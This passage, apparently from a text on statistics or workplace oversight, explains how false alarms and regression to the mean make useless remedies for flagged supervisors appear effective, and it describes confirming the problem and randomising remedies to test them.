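An organisation can easily misjudge whether any of these remedies works. With a threshold of 4 in the earlier table, 30 of the 31 supervisors who set off an alarm were flagged by mistake. Their scores would return to normal whatever was done, so even a useless remedy would appear to work 97% of the time. To find out what helps, the organisation would have to confirm the problem with a second check, then assign remedies at random and leave some supervisors without one while someone else watches their agents.
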